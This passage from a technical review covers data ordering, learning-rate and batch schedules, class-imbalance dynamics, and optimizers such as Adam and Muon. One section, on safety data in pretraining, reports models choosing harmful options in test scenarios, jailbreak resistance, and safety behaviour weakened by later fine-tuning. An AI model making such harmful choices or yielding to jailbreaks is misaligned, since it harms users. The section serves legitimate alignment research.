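so the learning rate $\eta_t$ multiplies the direct contribution of the minibatch at step $t$. Suppose the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero. The last tenth of the data then arrives at 5% of the peak rate on average, and accounts for only 1% of the sum of all the learning rates. At a constant rate it would account for 10%.

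Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that decaying the learning rate cancels much of the benefit of saving the best data for last. Smaller steps limit the noise from minibatches, but they also shrink the part of each update that steadily lowers the loss.

To test the argument, Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. A classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to high-quality sources. The researchers compared shuffled text with text sorted in ascending or descending order of score. They combined these orders with a constant learning rate and with two common decay schedules: cosine, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, and warmup-stable-decay, which holds it steady and lowers it only in the last part.

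At a constant learning rate, sorting the training data from worst to best gave a clearly lower loss on held-out, high-quality text than shuffling did. With the opposite order, the loss rose over time. This is probably partly because the worst-to-best run ended on text much like the test text. Most of the advantage of worst-to-best sorting disappeared under either form of learning-rate decay, and it shrank further as the decay phase grew longer or the final rate came closer to zero.

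The benchmark scores follow a similar pattern. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.1% | 49.7% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.9% | 51.0% |

Checkpoint averaging takes a weighted average of the last few saved versions of a model, six in this case. Random errors in the weights partly cancel in the average, as they do under decay, but the training steps stay large. Averaging did slightly worse than warmup-stable-decay when the text was shuffled, but better than every decay schedule in the table when the text was sorted.

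Combining averaging with a moderate decay of the learning rate, to about a third of its peak, gave the best results, raising the average score by 1.64 percentage points over shuffled text with standard decay. Among the final rates tested for both orders, shuffled text did best with one near zero and sorted text with one about a hundred times higher. A schedule tuned on shuffled text therefore puts sorted text at a disadvantage.

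In runs that trained on ordinary text and then on better text (mid-training), sorting the data within both phases and averaging checkpoints gained 1.2 points over the standard recipe. Sorting only the mid-training data gave no improvement.

### Measuring which parts of a run a model retains

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measure how well a finished model retains data from each part of its training. They train on shuffled text, keep the final weights $w_T$, and run every training batch $B_t$ through the finished model in the original order. The training re-evaluation curve is the resulting loss at each position,

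$$L_{\text{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\, w_T).$$

Because the text is shuffled, no part of the run has harder text on average. A flat curve would mean the model retains all parts equally well. In practice the curve usually has a valley, and the valley's position depends mainly on the optimizer settings.

AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly at each step in addition to applying an update $u_t$:

$$w_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t,$$

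where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. By the end of training, the update from step $i$ has the coefficient

$$\eta_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The first factor is the learning-rate weight from before. The product is the shrinkage from all later steps, which erodes early updates most. At a constant rate, an update fades to about 37% of its original size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Dividing by the length of the run gives the AdamW timescale,

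$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 50,000 training steps, an update fades to this extent in 10,000 steps, so $\tau$ is 0.2.

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, late updates are small from the start and early ones have faded. The coefficient is largest at a fraction of about $\sqrt{\tau}$ before the end, ignoring warm-up. For $\tau = 0.04$, this is four-fifths of the way through the run. Early updates also lose value because the rest of the network changes after them. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the shape of the curve as

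$$\hat L_{\text{re}}(x) = 1 - \sqrt{c(x)}\;x^m,$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed, $c(x)$ is the coefficient rescaled to a maximum of 1, and $m$ is a fitted exponent. The factor $x^m$ moves the predicted valley later.

Runs with different learning rates, batch sizes or weight decay had nearly the same curve if their timescales matched. A rule for $m$ fitted on models with 111 million parameters predicted the curves of models with up to 3.3 billion, with correlations of about 0.98. Large changes to AdamW's momentum settings hardly altered the curve's shape. Momentum strongly affects what happens when two neighbouring steps are swapped, but it averages gradients over a period that is short compared with a whole run.

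### Moving good data through ten segments

The curve is useful for planning only if new data have a larger effect in the valley than elsewhere. To test whether they do, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture. They divided the run into ten equal segments and trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different segment. They then measured each model's loss on held-out text from the code-rich mixture. They repeated the experiment with three learning-rate schedules.

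Under every schedule, the code-rich text helped most in the segment where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The most informative schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. There, the text helped most just before the cut, while the steps were still large, even though the ordinary training loss falls quickly after such a cut.

The curve may also explain why finishing pretraining on the GSM8K training problems helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero. They proposed this explanation after the result was known, and the larger model may also have had less to gain.

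A test on a larger model showed small effects in the predicted direction. The researchers continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for 18 billion tokens, including a block of 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics. At all three learning rates they tried, the block lowered the loss on mathematical text more when it came halfway through than at the end. At the highest rate, even the better placement left the model worse than it was before the continued training.

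Re-evaluation curves identify a good position for data under a given learning-rate schedule. They are much less reliable for choosing between schedules, because a lower point on one run's curve doesn't reliably mean a better result than a higher point on another's.

### Designing the two schedules together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varies both schedules, in over 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion, of which a fixed share was mathematics. If mathematics makes up a share $\alpha$ of these tokens and a share $\gamma$ of each batch once it appears, it has to enter at step

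$$T\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right).$$

If mathematical text makes up 10% of the training data, it can fill every batch in the last tenth of the steps or half of each batch in the last fifth.

When the learning rate fell throughout this extra training, the earlier, mixed arrangement gave the lower final loss on mathematics. When the rate was constant, the ranking reversed and the pure block at the end did best. The reversal also occurred with other amounts of mathematics data and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Under both schedules, the pure block gave a higher loss on general text.

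The researchers then kept each data schedule fixed and varied when the learning rate began to decay. In all 19 comparisons, decay worked best when it began well after the mathematics was added and took up only the last 10–40% of the period that included it. The new data arrived while the steps were still large, and a short decay at the end removed some of the noise. Luo and colleagues instead advise stopping at a fairly high rate and averaging checkpoints, but both recipes keep the learning rate high for most of the valuable data.

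Changing the batch size is another way to do this. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model that splits the final error into a part due to too few updates and a part due to noise. Smaller batches give more updates from the same number of tokens but make each update noisier, and this added noise matters less when the data are clean. The paper's schedule therefore lowers the batch size when the good data arrive, holds it there, and raises it at the end. In mid-training on 108 billion tokens, a 15-billion-parameter model scored on average 1.7 points higher with this schedule than with warmup-stable-decay, and 3.0 points higher than with cosine decay.

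Their theory also implies that many placements of the good data work equally well when noise is the main limit and the batch size follows the best schedule for each kind of data. When the number of updates is the main limit, the good data should come last.

### Sorting a whole corpus by difficulty

Text quality is different from difficulty, so an easy-to-hard order does not necessarily put the best text last. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (*Beyond Random Sampling*, 2026) trained over 200 models to test easy-to-hard orders. The main experiments trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Their six measures of difficulty included readability, variety of vocabulary, document length and how well the text compresses.

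Under strict sorting, five of the six measures gave higher benchmark scores than shuffling for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary variety ended with a best score 1.8% above shuffling. Sorting by perplexity did well at first and then fell back, perhaps because the least predictable documents were often noisy. Across the successful set-ups, models reached the baseline's performance in 18–45% fewer steps. Using a curriculum only as a warm-up before shuffled text improved results by up to 3.5%.

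Some of these comparisons changed the composition of the data as well as their order. One schedule divided the text into ten levels and took 26% of its tokens from the easiest level and 0.3% from the hardest. The strict sorting experiment avoids this problem, since every model was trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

Luo and colleagues attribute the modest results of earlier curricula to learning-rate decay and cite Zhang and colleagues' study as one example. But Zhang and colleagues report using a fixed learning rate, so decay can't explain why their gains narrowed. Because the rate was fixed, it is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain in a run that ends with the usual decay.

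In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) followed training for much longer. They trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, always using the same fixed-length samples. They presented the samples either in random order or sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety. For the largest model, they compared only the random and verb-variety orders.

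To look for phases of learning, they computed 14 statistics of the weights at many points in training and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each point to one of a few unobserved states. They fitted one such model to the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders. The runs passed through the same sequence of states, but the data order affected how long they stayed in each. This suggests that sorting changes which data a network trains on during each phase without creating new phases, at least in very small models.

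Order had clearer effects on the stability of small models. One measure was the gradient noise scale,

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2},$$

where $G$ is the full gradient and $\Sigma$ describes how single-example gradients vary around it. Up to 70 million parameters, the noise scale tended to be higher with random order, especially late in training. Up to 160 million, random order also led to a late deterioration in the output layer, whose activity became concentrated in a few directions while the loss got worse. These differences were small at 410 million parameters and at 1 billion.

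Changing the data order improved some skills and harmed others. The verb order raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average across the models with up to 410 million parameters, but it did not help the largest of these models. The frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb order in a small model. Accuracy was lower for most of training and the late advantage disappeared, so the direction of sorting mattered. But the output layer still deteriorated much less than with random order, so some of the stability came from sorting in either direction.

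Sorting also changed when text from each source appeared. The frequency order put more code and technical questions early, medical abstracts near the middle and web pages late. The reversed run also flipped the order of sources, so it can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from that of subject matter. Sorting within each source and keeping the mixture of sources constant would be a better test.

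The two studies seem to disagree about timing, since Zhang and colleagues found most of the benefit early and Elgaar and Amiri found it late. Their runs are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues trained their main models on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Elgaar and Amiri trained their smallest model on over 21,000. Elgaar and Amiri found little difference between orders at 10 to 60 billion tokens, and the late problems they describe occur in models trained far beyond their capacity. Neither result is strong evidence that sorting by difficulty would help a large model at the end of a normal run.

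### When safety data enter pretraining

Several experiments from 2026 vary when pretraining first includes data meant to make a model behave safely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web text rewritten with warnings, examples of refusals, and, in some runs, harmful text marked with a special tag. These data entered at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never, and the models trained only on safe text until then.

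With ordinary text generation, introducing safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics problems, starting at 20% did best. Starting from the beginning was better with a search method that discards continuations the model is likely to tag as harmful. An earlier start also meant more safety data, but more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount of data can't fully explain the results.

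In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. When these documents appeared throughout training, the share of harmful choices in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9% before post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Adding them only near the end changed the base models even more. After post-training, the share was 13.2% with documents throughout training and 15.2% with documents in the last 1%. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

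Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data more closely in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a list of principles, into about 10% of the training documents. One model saw the comments throughout pretraining, and another saw the same comments only in mid-training. For the second model, the original documents reappeared as context, but only the comments counted towards the loss. All models then had the same post-training.

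At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the model with early comments chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. It also scored 14 points higher on difficult questions about the principles. These gaps were about 4 and 7 points in smaller models with less training. The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers had the same style as the comments.

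Late comments were at least as good as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on chemistry texts weakened this resistance in every model, whereas the early-comment models kept their lead on values. Mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. The learning rate also fell during mid-training, so the late comments may have had less influence on values partly because the training steps were smaller. Varying when the learning rate decays, as well as when the comments appear, would test this.

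*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with texts about music. The model saw every music text once, either mixed into pretraining or in a separate stage afterwards. Moving more of the texts into pretraining raised the loss on music just after the separate stage, but lowered it after later training on chemistry. Developers preparing a model for others to fine-tune would therefore have chosen the wrong arrangement if they had tested only just after the separate stage.

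Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of mid-training for safety survive later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews results in which some effects persisted through reinforcement learning, while others tended to disappear when models learned to reason at length.

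## Why rare classes are learned late

In the linear network described earlier, rarity delays learning only because the relevant examples come further apart during training. In an ordinary classifier, a training step that helps with a common class can also make the network worse at a rare one, so performance on the rare class may fall before it improves.

### How a common class raises the loss on a rare one

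Take a classifier with a majority class and a minority class. Let $L_{\text{maj}}$ and $L_{\text{min}}$ be the parts of the average loss that come from the examples of each class, so that $L = L_{\text{maj}} + L_{\text{min}}$. The gradient splits in the same way into two per-class gradients, $g_{\text{maj}}$ and $g_{\text{min}}$. A small step of gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta(g_{\text{maj}} + g_{\text{min}})$, which changes the minority's loss by about

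$$\Delta L_{\text{min}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{min}}\cdot(g_{\text{min}} + g_{\text{maj}}) = -\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha), \qquad C = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{maj}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. The minority's loss falls only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0,$$

a condition that Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) derive in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. If the gradients have equal length, the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If $C = 60$, then $\cos\alpha$ must be above $-1/60$, so the gradients can be at most about 91 degrees apart. For the majority class the ratio is $1/60$ instead of 60, and the corresponding condition always holds.

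Early in training, $C$ is roughly proportional to the imbalance ratio. The condition can easily fail, as an example from logistic regression shows. The gradient from one example is its input multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, with opposite signs for the two classes. Suppose 60 majority examples share one input, a single minority example has another, and the two inputs have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. An untrained classifier gives every label a probability of 0.5, so $C = 60$. The opposite signs make $\cos\alpha = -0.5$, so $1 + C\cos\alpha = -29$. The minority's loss rises 29 times as fast as it would fall if the classifier followed the minority's gradient alone.

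The minority's loss stops rising once the majority's errors are small. In this example, $C$ equals 60 times the ratio of the classifier's error probability on the majority to that on the minority. The minority's loss therefore starts to fall once the error probability on the majority is less than a thirtieth of that on the minority.

The ratio $C$ matters here, and class sizes affect it only indirectly. Francazi and colleagues note that a difference in difficulty between two equally common classes could have the same effect. They also note that $C$ stops tracking the imbalance ratio later in training, which limits methods that weight each class by its number of examples.

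### The initial drop in minority recall

Francazi and colleagues trained a network by full-batch gradient descent on data with 60 majority examples for every minority example. Within the first epoch, recall (the share of a class's examples classified correctly) rose to 100% for the majority and fell to zero for the minority. They call this the minority initial drop. The drop resembles the early constant outputs described earlier, but the derivation above does not need a bias term or any other constant input. Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the minority to grow with the imbalance ratio, because the majority's gradient has to shrink by about that factor first.

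To remove the drop, they divided each class's gradient by its own length before adding them:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k\left(\frac{g_{\text{maj}}}{\lVert g_{\text{maj}}\rVert} + \frac{g_{\text{min}}}{\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert}\right).$$

With this per-class normalization, a small step changes the minority's loss by about $-\eta\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert(1+\cos\alpha)$. The formula no longer contains the ratio of the gradients' lengths, so both classes' losses fall unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Francazi and colleagues proved this for smooth losses, convex or not, with small enough steps.

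In the 60:1 experiment, normalization eliminated the drop. After about 200 epochs, the network had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. The gain also appeared on a test set with equal class sizes. It may come from where each method can stop. Ordinary gradient descent can stop where the two per-class gradients cancel. If they aren't zero there, the minority class's average gradient per example is 60 times as large as the majority's. The normalized method can stop wherever the two gradients point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths, so class sizes no longer determine the trade-off between the classes.

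### Why small batches need more than normalization

Per-class normalization did not prevent the drop when Francazi and colleagues used minibatches. A minibatch contains few minority examples, so their average gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient over the whole minority class. Normalization rescales that estimate but doesn't correct its direction.

The size of the effect follows from some geometry. Suppose the noise in a single example's gradient is at right angles to the class's true gradient and $s$ times as long. Averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the noise to $s/\sqrt{n}$. After normalization, the part of the step that points in the right direction has length

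$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/n}} \approx 1 - \frac{s^2}{2n}.$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ and matches the formula that Francazi and colleagues derive for more general noise. With $s = 4$ and a minibatch of 240 majority and 4 minority examples, the majority class keeps 97% of its step and the minority class only 45%. The rest of the minority's step goes in a random direction.

To test this explanation, the researchers enlarged the minority class's part of each step until both classes moved equally far along their full gradients, and the drop disappeared. This correction is too slow for ordinary use because it requires the full gradients, which they recomputed every five steps.

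Oversampling takes less computation. In these experiments, every minibatch contained equal numbers of examples from each class, so the two classes' gradients came from the same number of examples. This avoided the initial drop in every experiment. Adding per-class normalization sometimes improved results further, especially in one case with higher imbalance. At a 60:1 imbalance, oversampling also makes each minority example appear 60 times as often as each majority example.

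### How the number of rare examples matters

In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 30 two-class tabular datasets with majority-to-minority ratios from about 2 to 129. They used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. In most cases, training accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% in the early epochs, while accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs.

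The exceptions suggest that the number of minority examples and the separation between the classes both matter. The table lists four of the datasets. The silhouette coefficient measures separation, with values near 1 for well-separated classes and near 0 for overlapping ones.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Minority examples | Silhouette coefficient | Early collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein homology | 111 | About 1,300 | 0.56 | No |
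| Network attacks | 100 | About 22 | 0.91 | No |
| Mammography | 42 | About 260 | 0.45 | No |
| *E. coli* | 39 | 7 | 0.46 | Yes |

Mammography and *E. coli* make the most useful comparison because their imbalance ratios and silhouette coefficients are similar. Mustapha and colleagues attribute the collapse on *E. coli* to its tiny minority class, but their choice of minibatches may have contributed. Each minibatch held between 1/100 and 1/32 of the dataset, so an epoch had at least 32 steps, and at most seven of them could include an *E. coli* minority example. Mammography minibatches averaged between three and eight minority examples. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so removing minority examples from one dataset while keeping the ratio fixed would give stronger evidence.

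The networks eventually fitted the minority training examples but often misclassified new ones. Random oversampling raised minority recall on the test data, partly by shifting errors onto the majority class, and left a large gap on the most imbalanced datasets. Oversampling repeats existing examples, so it doesn't show the network how new ones might differ.

### Why training first approaches a majority-only solution

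The condition on the angle describes one step. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study the whole path of training in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They compare the points where the gradient of the full loss $L$ is zero with the points where the gradient of $L_{\text{maj}}$ alone is zero. The second kind of point is a majority-only solution, which ignores the minority completely. Their main theorem makes four assumptions about a region of possible weights:

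- Wherever the gradient of $L_{\text{maj}}$ is shorter than some constant $c$, every eigenvalue of its Hessian has a size of at least $\delta$. The loss therefore has no flat directions near a solution.
- The Hessians of both losses change at a limited rate, $M$.
- The gradient and Hessian of $L_{\text{min}}$ never exceed a size $\tau$, which must be smaller than $c/2$, $\delta/8$ and $\delta^2/(32M)$.
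- The solutions lie far enough from the edge of the region.

Each full solution then has exactly one majority-only partner, at a distance of at most

$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}.$$

Near a majority-only solution, the gradient of $L_{\text{maj}}$ grows by roughly $\delta$ or more per unit of distance, while the minority's gradient is at most $\tau$. The two can therefore cancel only within a distance of about $\tau/\delta$. The theorem uses a larger constant to allow for changes in curvature. A second theorem shows that, outside balls of radius $2\tau/\delta$ around the majority-only solutions, every sufficiently small gradient step on the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. Gradient descent can therefore trade majority performance for minority performance only inside those balls.

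An example with one weight shows how gradient descent can take many steps to cover a short distance. Let $L_{\text{maj}} = \tfrac12 w^2$ and $L_{\text{min}} = \tfrac{0.01}{2}(w-1)^2$. The majority loss alone is minimized at $w = 0$, and the sum of the two losses is minimized at $w \approx 0.0099$. Starting from $-2$ with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent on the sum takes about 520 steps to reach 0, then another 230 to cover 90% of the remaining distance to 0.0099. Almost a third of the steps cover less than half a percent of the distance because the gradient is tiny near the solution.

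Bachoc and colleagues also prove lower bounds on both times. If no curvature exceeds $\Lambda$, reaching the majority-only solution takes at least $\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{\delta D}{4\tau}$, where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the full solution. This bound grows as the minority gets weaker. Closing all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining gap takes at least $\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$. This second bound does not depend on the imbalance, so it explains why catching up takes time but not why it should take longer for a rarer class.

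The first assumption is also hard to satisfy, because large networks usually have many flat directions, such as those that rescale two layers in opposite ways. Bachoc and colleagues note that a small penalty on the weights can remove these directions. But $\delta$ may then be tiny, and the theorem would apply only to an extremely weak minority.

### How long the network takes to catch up

Bachoc and colleagues measured the gap in a real network using a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 3% minority images. They trained a ResNet-18 on the majority class alone, then continued from those weights with all the data. Over 30 runs, the network took an average of 469 epochs to settle at the full solution, although the weights moved by only 0.6% of their total length.

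This start is deliberately unfavourable, since training normally begins from random weights. From a random start, the network reached 99% overall accuracy after 100 epochs and 99% accuracy on the minority after 140. Reaching the same minority accuracy from the unfavourable start took 600 epochs. When the minority makes up 3% of the data, a network can score 99% overall while misclassifying a third of the minority, so stopping at that score could leave the minority poorly learned.

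The researchers then reduced the number of images in one class of the full CIFAR-10 dataset and kept the other nine classes at 5,000 images each. They measured how much longer accuracy on the reduced class took to reach 90% than overall accuracy did, as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took.

| Share of the class kept | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450% | 292% | 145% |
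| 10% | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 30% | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The delay grew with the imbalance in all three networks and was shortest in ResNet-101, the largest. It also depends on the accuracy threshold. At 99% accuracy, the delay for ResNet-18 with 1% of the class was 61%. On census data where high-income women were the minority, at 3% of the training set, a different kind of network needed 416% more time to reach 90% accuracy.

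### Thousands of rare classes

In a two-class problem with a 99:1 ratio, a network that ignores the minority class still does well on average. But a model that predicts the next word has tens of thousands of classes, and the rare ones together make up a large share of the text. By Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the ten most common make up 26% of the text. The 49,000 words below rank 1,000 make up 34%, although each appears less than once in 11,000 words. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call this pattern heavy-tailed class imbalance in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*.

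"Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models" reports an experiment with a small GPT-2 model in which words were sorted by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the data. Plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, so the average loss fell slowly. Adam made progress on all ten.

A simplified problem shows why. Give each class $k$ its own weight $w_k$, with loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ and frequency $p_k$. Gradient descent multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta p_k$ at each step, so after $t$ steps

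$$w_k(t) = (1-\eta p_k)^t\, w_k(0).$$

The most common class limits the learning rate because, at rates above $2/p_1$, its weight would overshoot the target by more at every step. With a learning rate of $\eta = 1/p_1$ and class frequencies that follow Zipf's law, the most common class reaches its target in one step. The class at rank 1,000 needs 693 steps to get halfway, and the class at rank 10,000 needs 6,931.

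Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Without the averaging, it becomes sign descent, which uses only the gradient's sign:

$$w_k(t+1) = w_k(t) - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(p_k w_k(t)\big).$$

Class frequency does not affect the sign of the gradient, so sign descent moves every weight at the same rate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting value of 1, every weight reaches zero in 100 steps, whatever its class. With a fixed step, the weights can then oscillate around the target, so the learning rate has to fall towards the end.

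Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear classifier in which all examples of a class have the same input and different classes have orthogonal inputs. With very small gradient steps, the loss on class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(p_k t)$, so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at the same rate for every class. This setting favours sign descent because each class has its own coordinate. It also leaves out the rise in a rare class's loss, which appears once the classifier has a bias term.

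### Testing whether frequency is the cause

Text differs from images in many ways, so Kunstner and colleagues gave image datasets the same kind of class imbalance as text. They started with about 5,000 images of each of the ten handwritten digits and added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each. The new images were copies of the digits with a small barcode in one corner that identified the class. The common and rare classes each made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both. Both methods had brought the loss to zero on the original digits, before the rare classes were added.

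A ResNet trained on ImageNet gave a similar result. Adam and gradient descent did about equally well when all classes were the same size, but Adam did better when class sizes followed Zipf's law. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent, as one would expect if their rarity was the problem.

The gap between the optimizers also appeared with full-batch training, so the random absence of rare classes from minibatches can't be its main cause. The directional noise that Francazi and colleagues studied is a separate effect that adds to the difficulty when batches are small.

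Imbalance alone does not always slow gradient descent. If every input is nearly orthogonal to all the others, the network learns each example separately, and common classes have no advantage. But examples of the same class usually resemble each other, so a step on one also helps the rest, which gives common classes an advantage. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's success, since the architecture probably contributes too.

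Training time also depends on the shape of the frequency distribution. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one, where the $k$-th most common word has frequency proportional to $1/k^a$. For $a = 1$, which is Zipf's law, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value scales roughly as $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ for gradient descent and $\sqrt{d}$ for sign descent, where $d$ is the vocabulary size.

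A rough solution with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ therefore scales equally well under both methods. For an accurate solution, the time gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, and the researchers estimate that sign descent is about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. When $a$ is above 1, a few common words account for most of the loss, and sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

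### Muon and rare facts

Sign descent treats each entry of a weight matrix separately, but a network may spread one fact over many entries. Muon, the optimizer that moves weak directions in a weight matrix as fast as strong ones, works on the matrix as a whole. Suppose a layer has to store two facts, one present in 90% of the examples and the other in 10%. Fact $i$ requires adding a multiple of $q_iq_i^\top$ to the weights, with $q_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $q_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The direction of steepest descent is

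$$0.9\,q_1q_1^\top + 0.1\,q_2q_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are positive, so sign descent replaces each with 1. This gives $2q_1q_1^\top$, which advances the common fact but not the rare one. Muon splits the matrix into its separate directions, which have strengths 0.9 and 0.1, and sets both strengths to 1. This gives $q_1q_1^\top + q_2q_2^\top$, which advances both facts equally. Sign descent would also advance them equally if each fact had its own entry on the diagonal.

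Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. Their model stores many facts in one matrix, using orthogonal representations, and each fact occurs at one of two frequencies. They compare optimizers after a single step large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability close to 1. Muon gives the worst-learned fact nearly the same probability, while with gradient descent its probability approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Sign descent can produce either outcome, depending on the representations.

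*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar model over many steps. Under gradient descent, the loss on each fact falls in inverse proportion to the fact's frequency multiplied by time, as in Kunstner and colleagues' theorem. Under Muon, the losses on all the facts fall exponentially at the same rate. Both analyses leave out Muon's momentum.

Wang and colleagues also trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared far more often than the rest. Gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Muon all quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. Adam did better than gradient descent on the rare people, and Muon did much better than Adam.

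The gain came mainly from using Muon for the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. On ordinary web text, training every layer with Adam gave a validation loss of 3.92, and using Muon for all the attention and feed-forward weights lowered it to 3.57. Using Muon only for the parts linked to stored facts gave 3.59, while using it only for the attention weights that determine which words the model looks at gave 3.89. This experiment did not separate rare from common words, so it does not show that Muon helps because of rarity.

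*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) trained a 9-million-parameter model on artificial data at three levels of imbalance. It measured normalized sharpness, which describes how strongly the loss curves along the optimizer's updates. More imbalance raised the sharpness for both Muon and Adam and widened the gap between the two.

### When nobody has labelled the rare group

Oversampling and per-class normalization require knowing which examples are rare. Changing the optimizer doesn't, so it can also help groups that nobody has identified. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) study this case in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*. They derive an upper bound on the time until training first reaches a point where a step could help some possible minority at the majority's expense. The bound grows as $1/\psi^2$ for gradient descent, but only as $1/\psi$ for sign descent and a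 simplified Muon, where $\psi$ measures the strength of the minority's influence on the gradient. Halving that influence quadruples the bound for gradient descent and doubles it for the other two.

Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove which optimizer is faster on a given problem, as Lezane and colleagues acknowledge, so they measured the times in linear regression on two datasets. The ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's scaled as $\psi^{-0.90}$ on one and $\psi^{-0.37}$ on the other. Both ratios increased as $\psi$ decreased, as the bounds suggest, but only the first exponent was close to the suggested $-1$.

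The researchers compared the optimizers by training neural networks on a version of CIFAR-10 with fewer car images. The table gives average accuracy over the first 30 iterations.

| Optimizer | Cars | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% |

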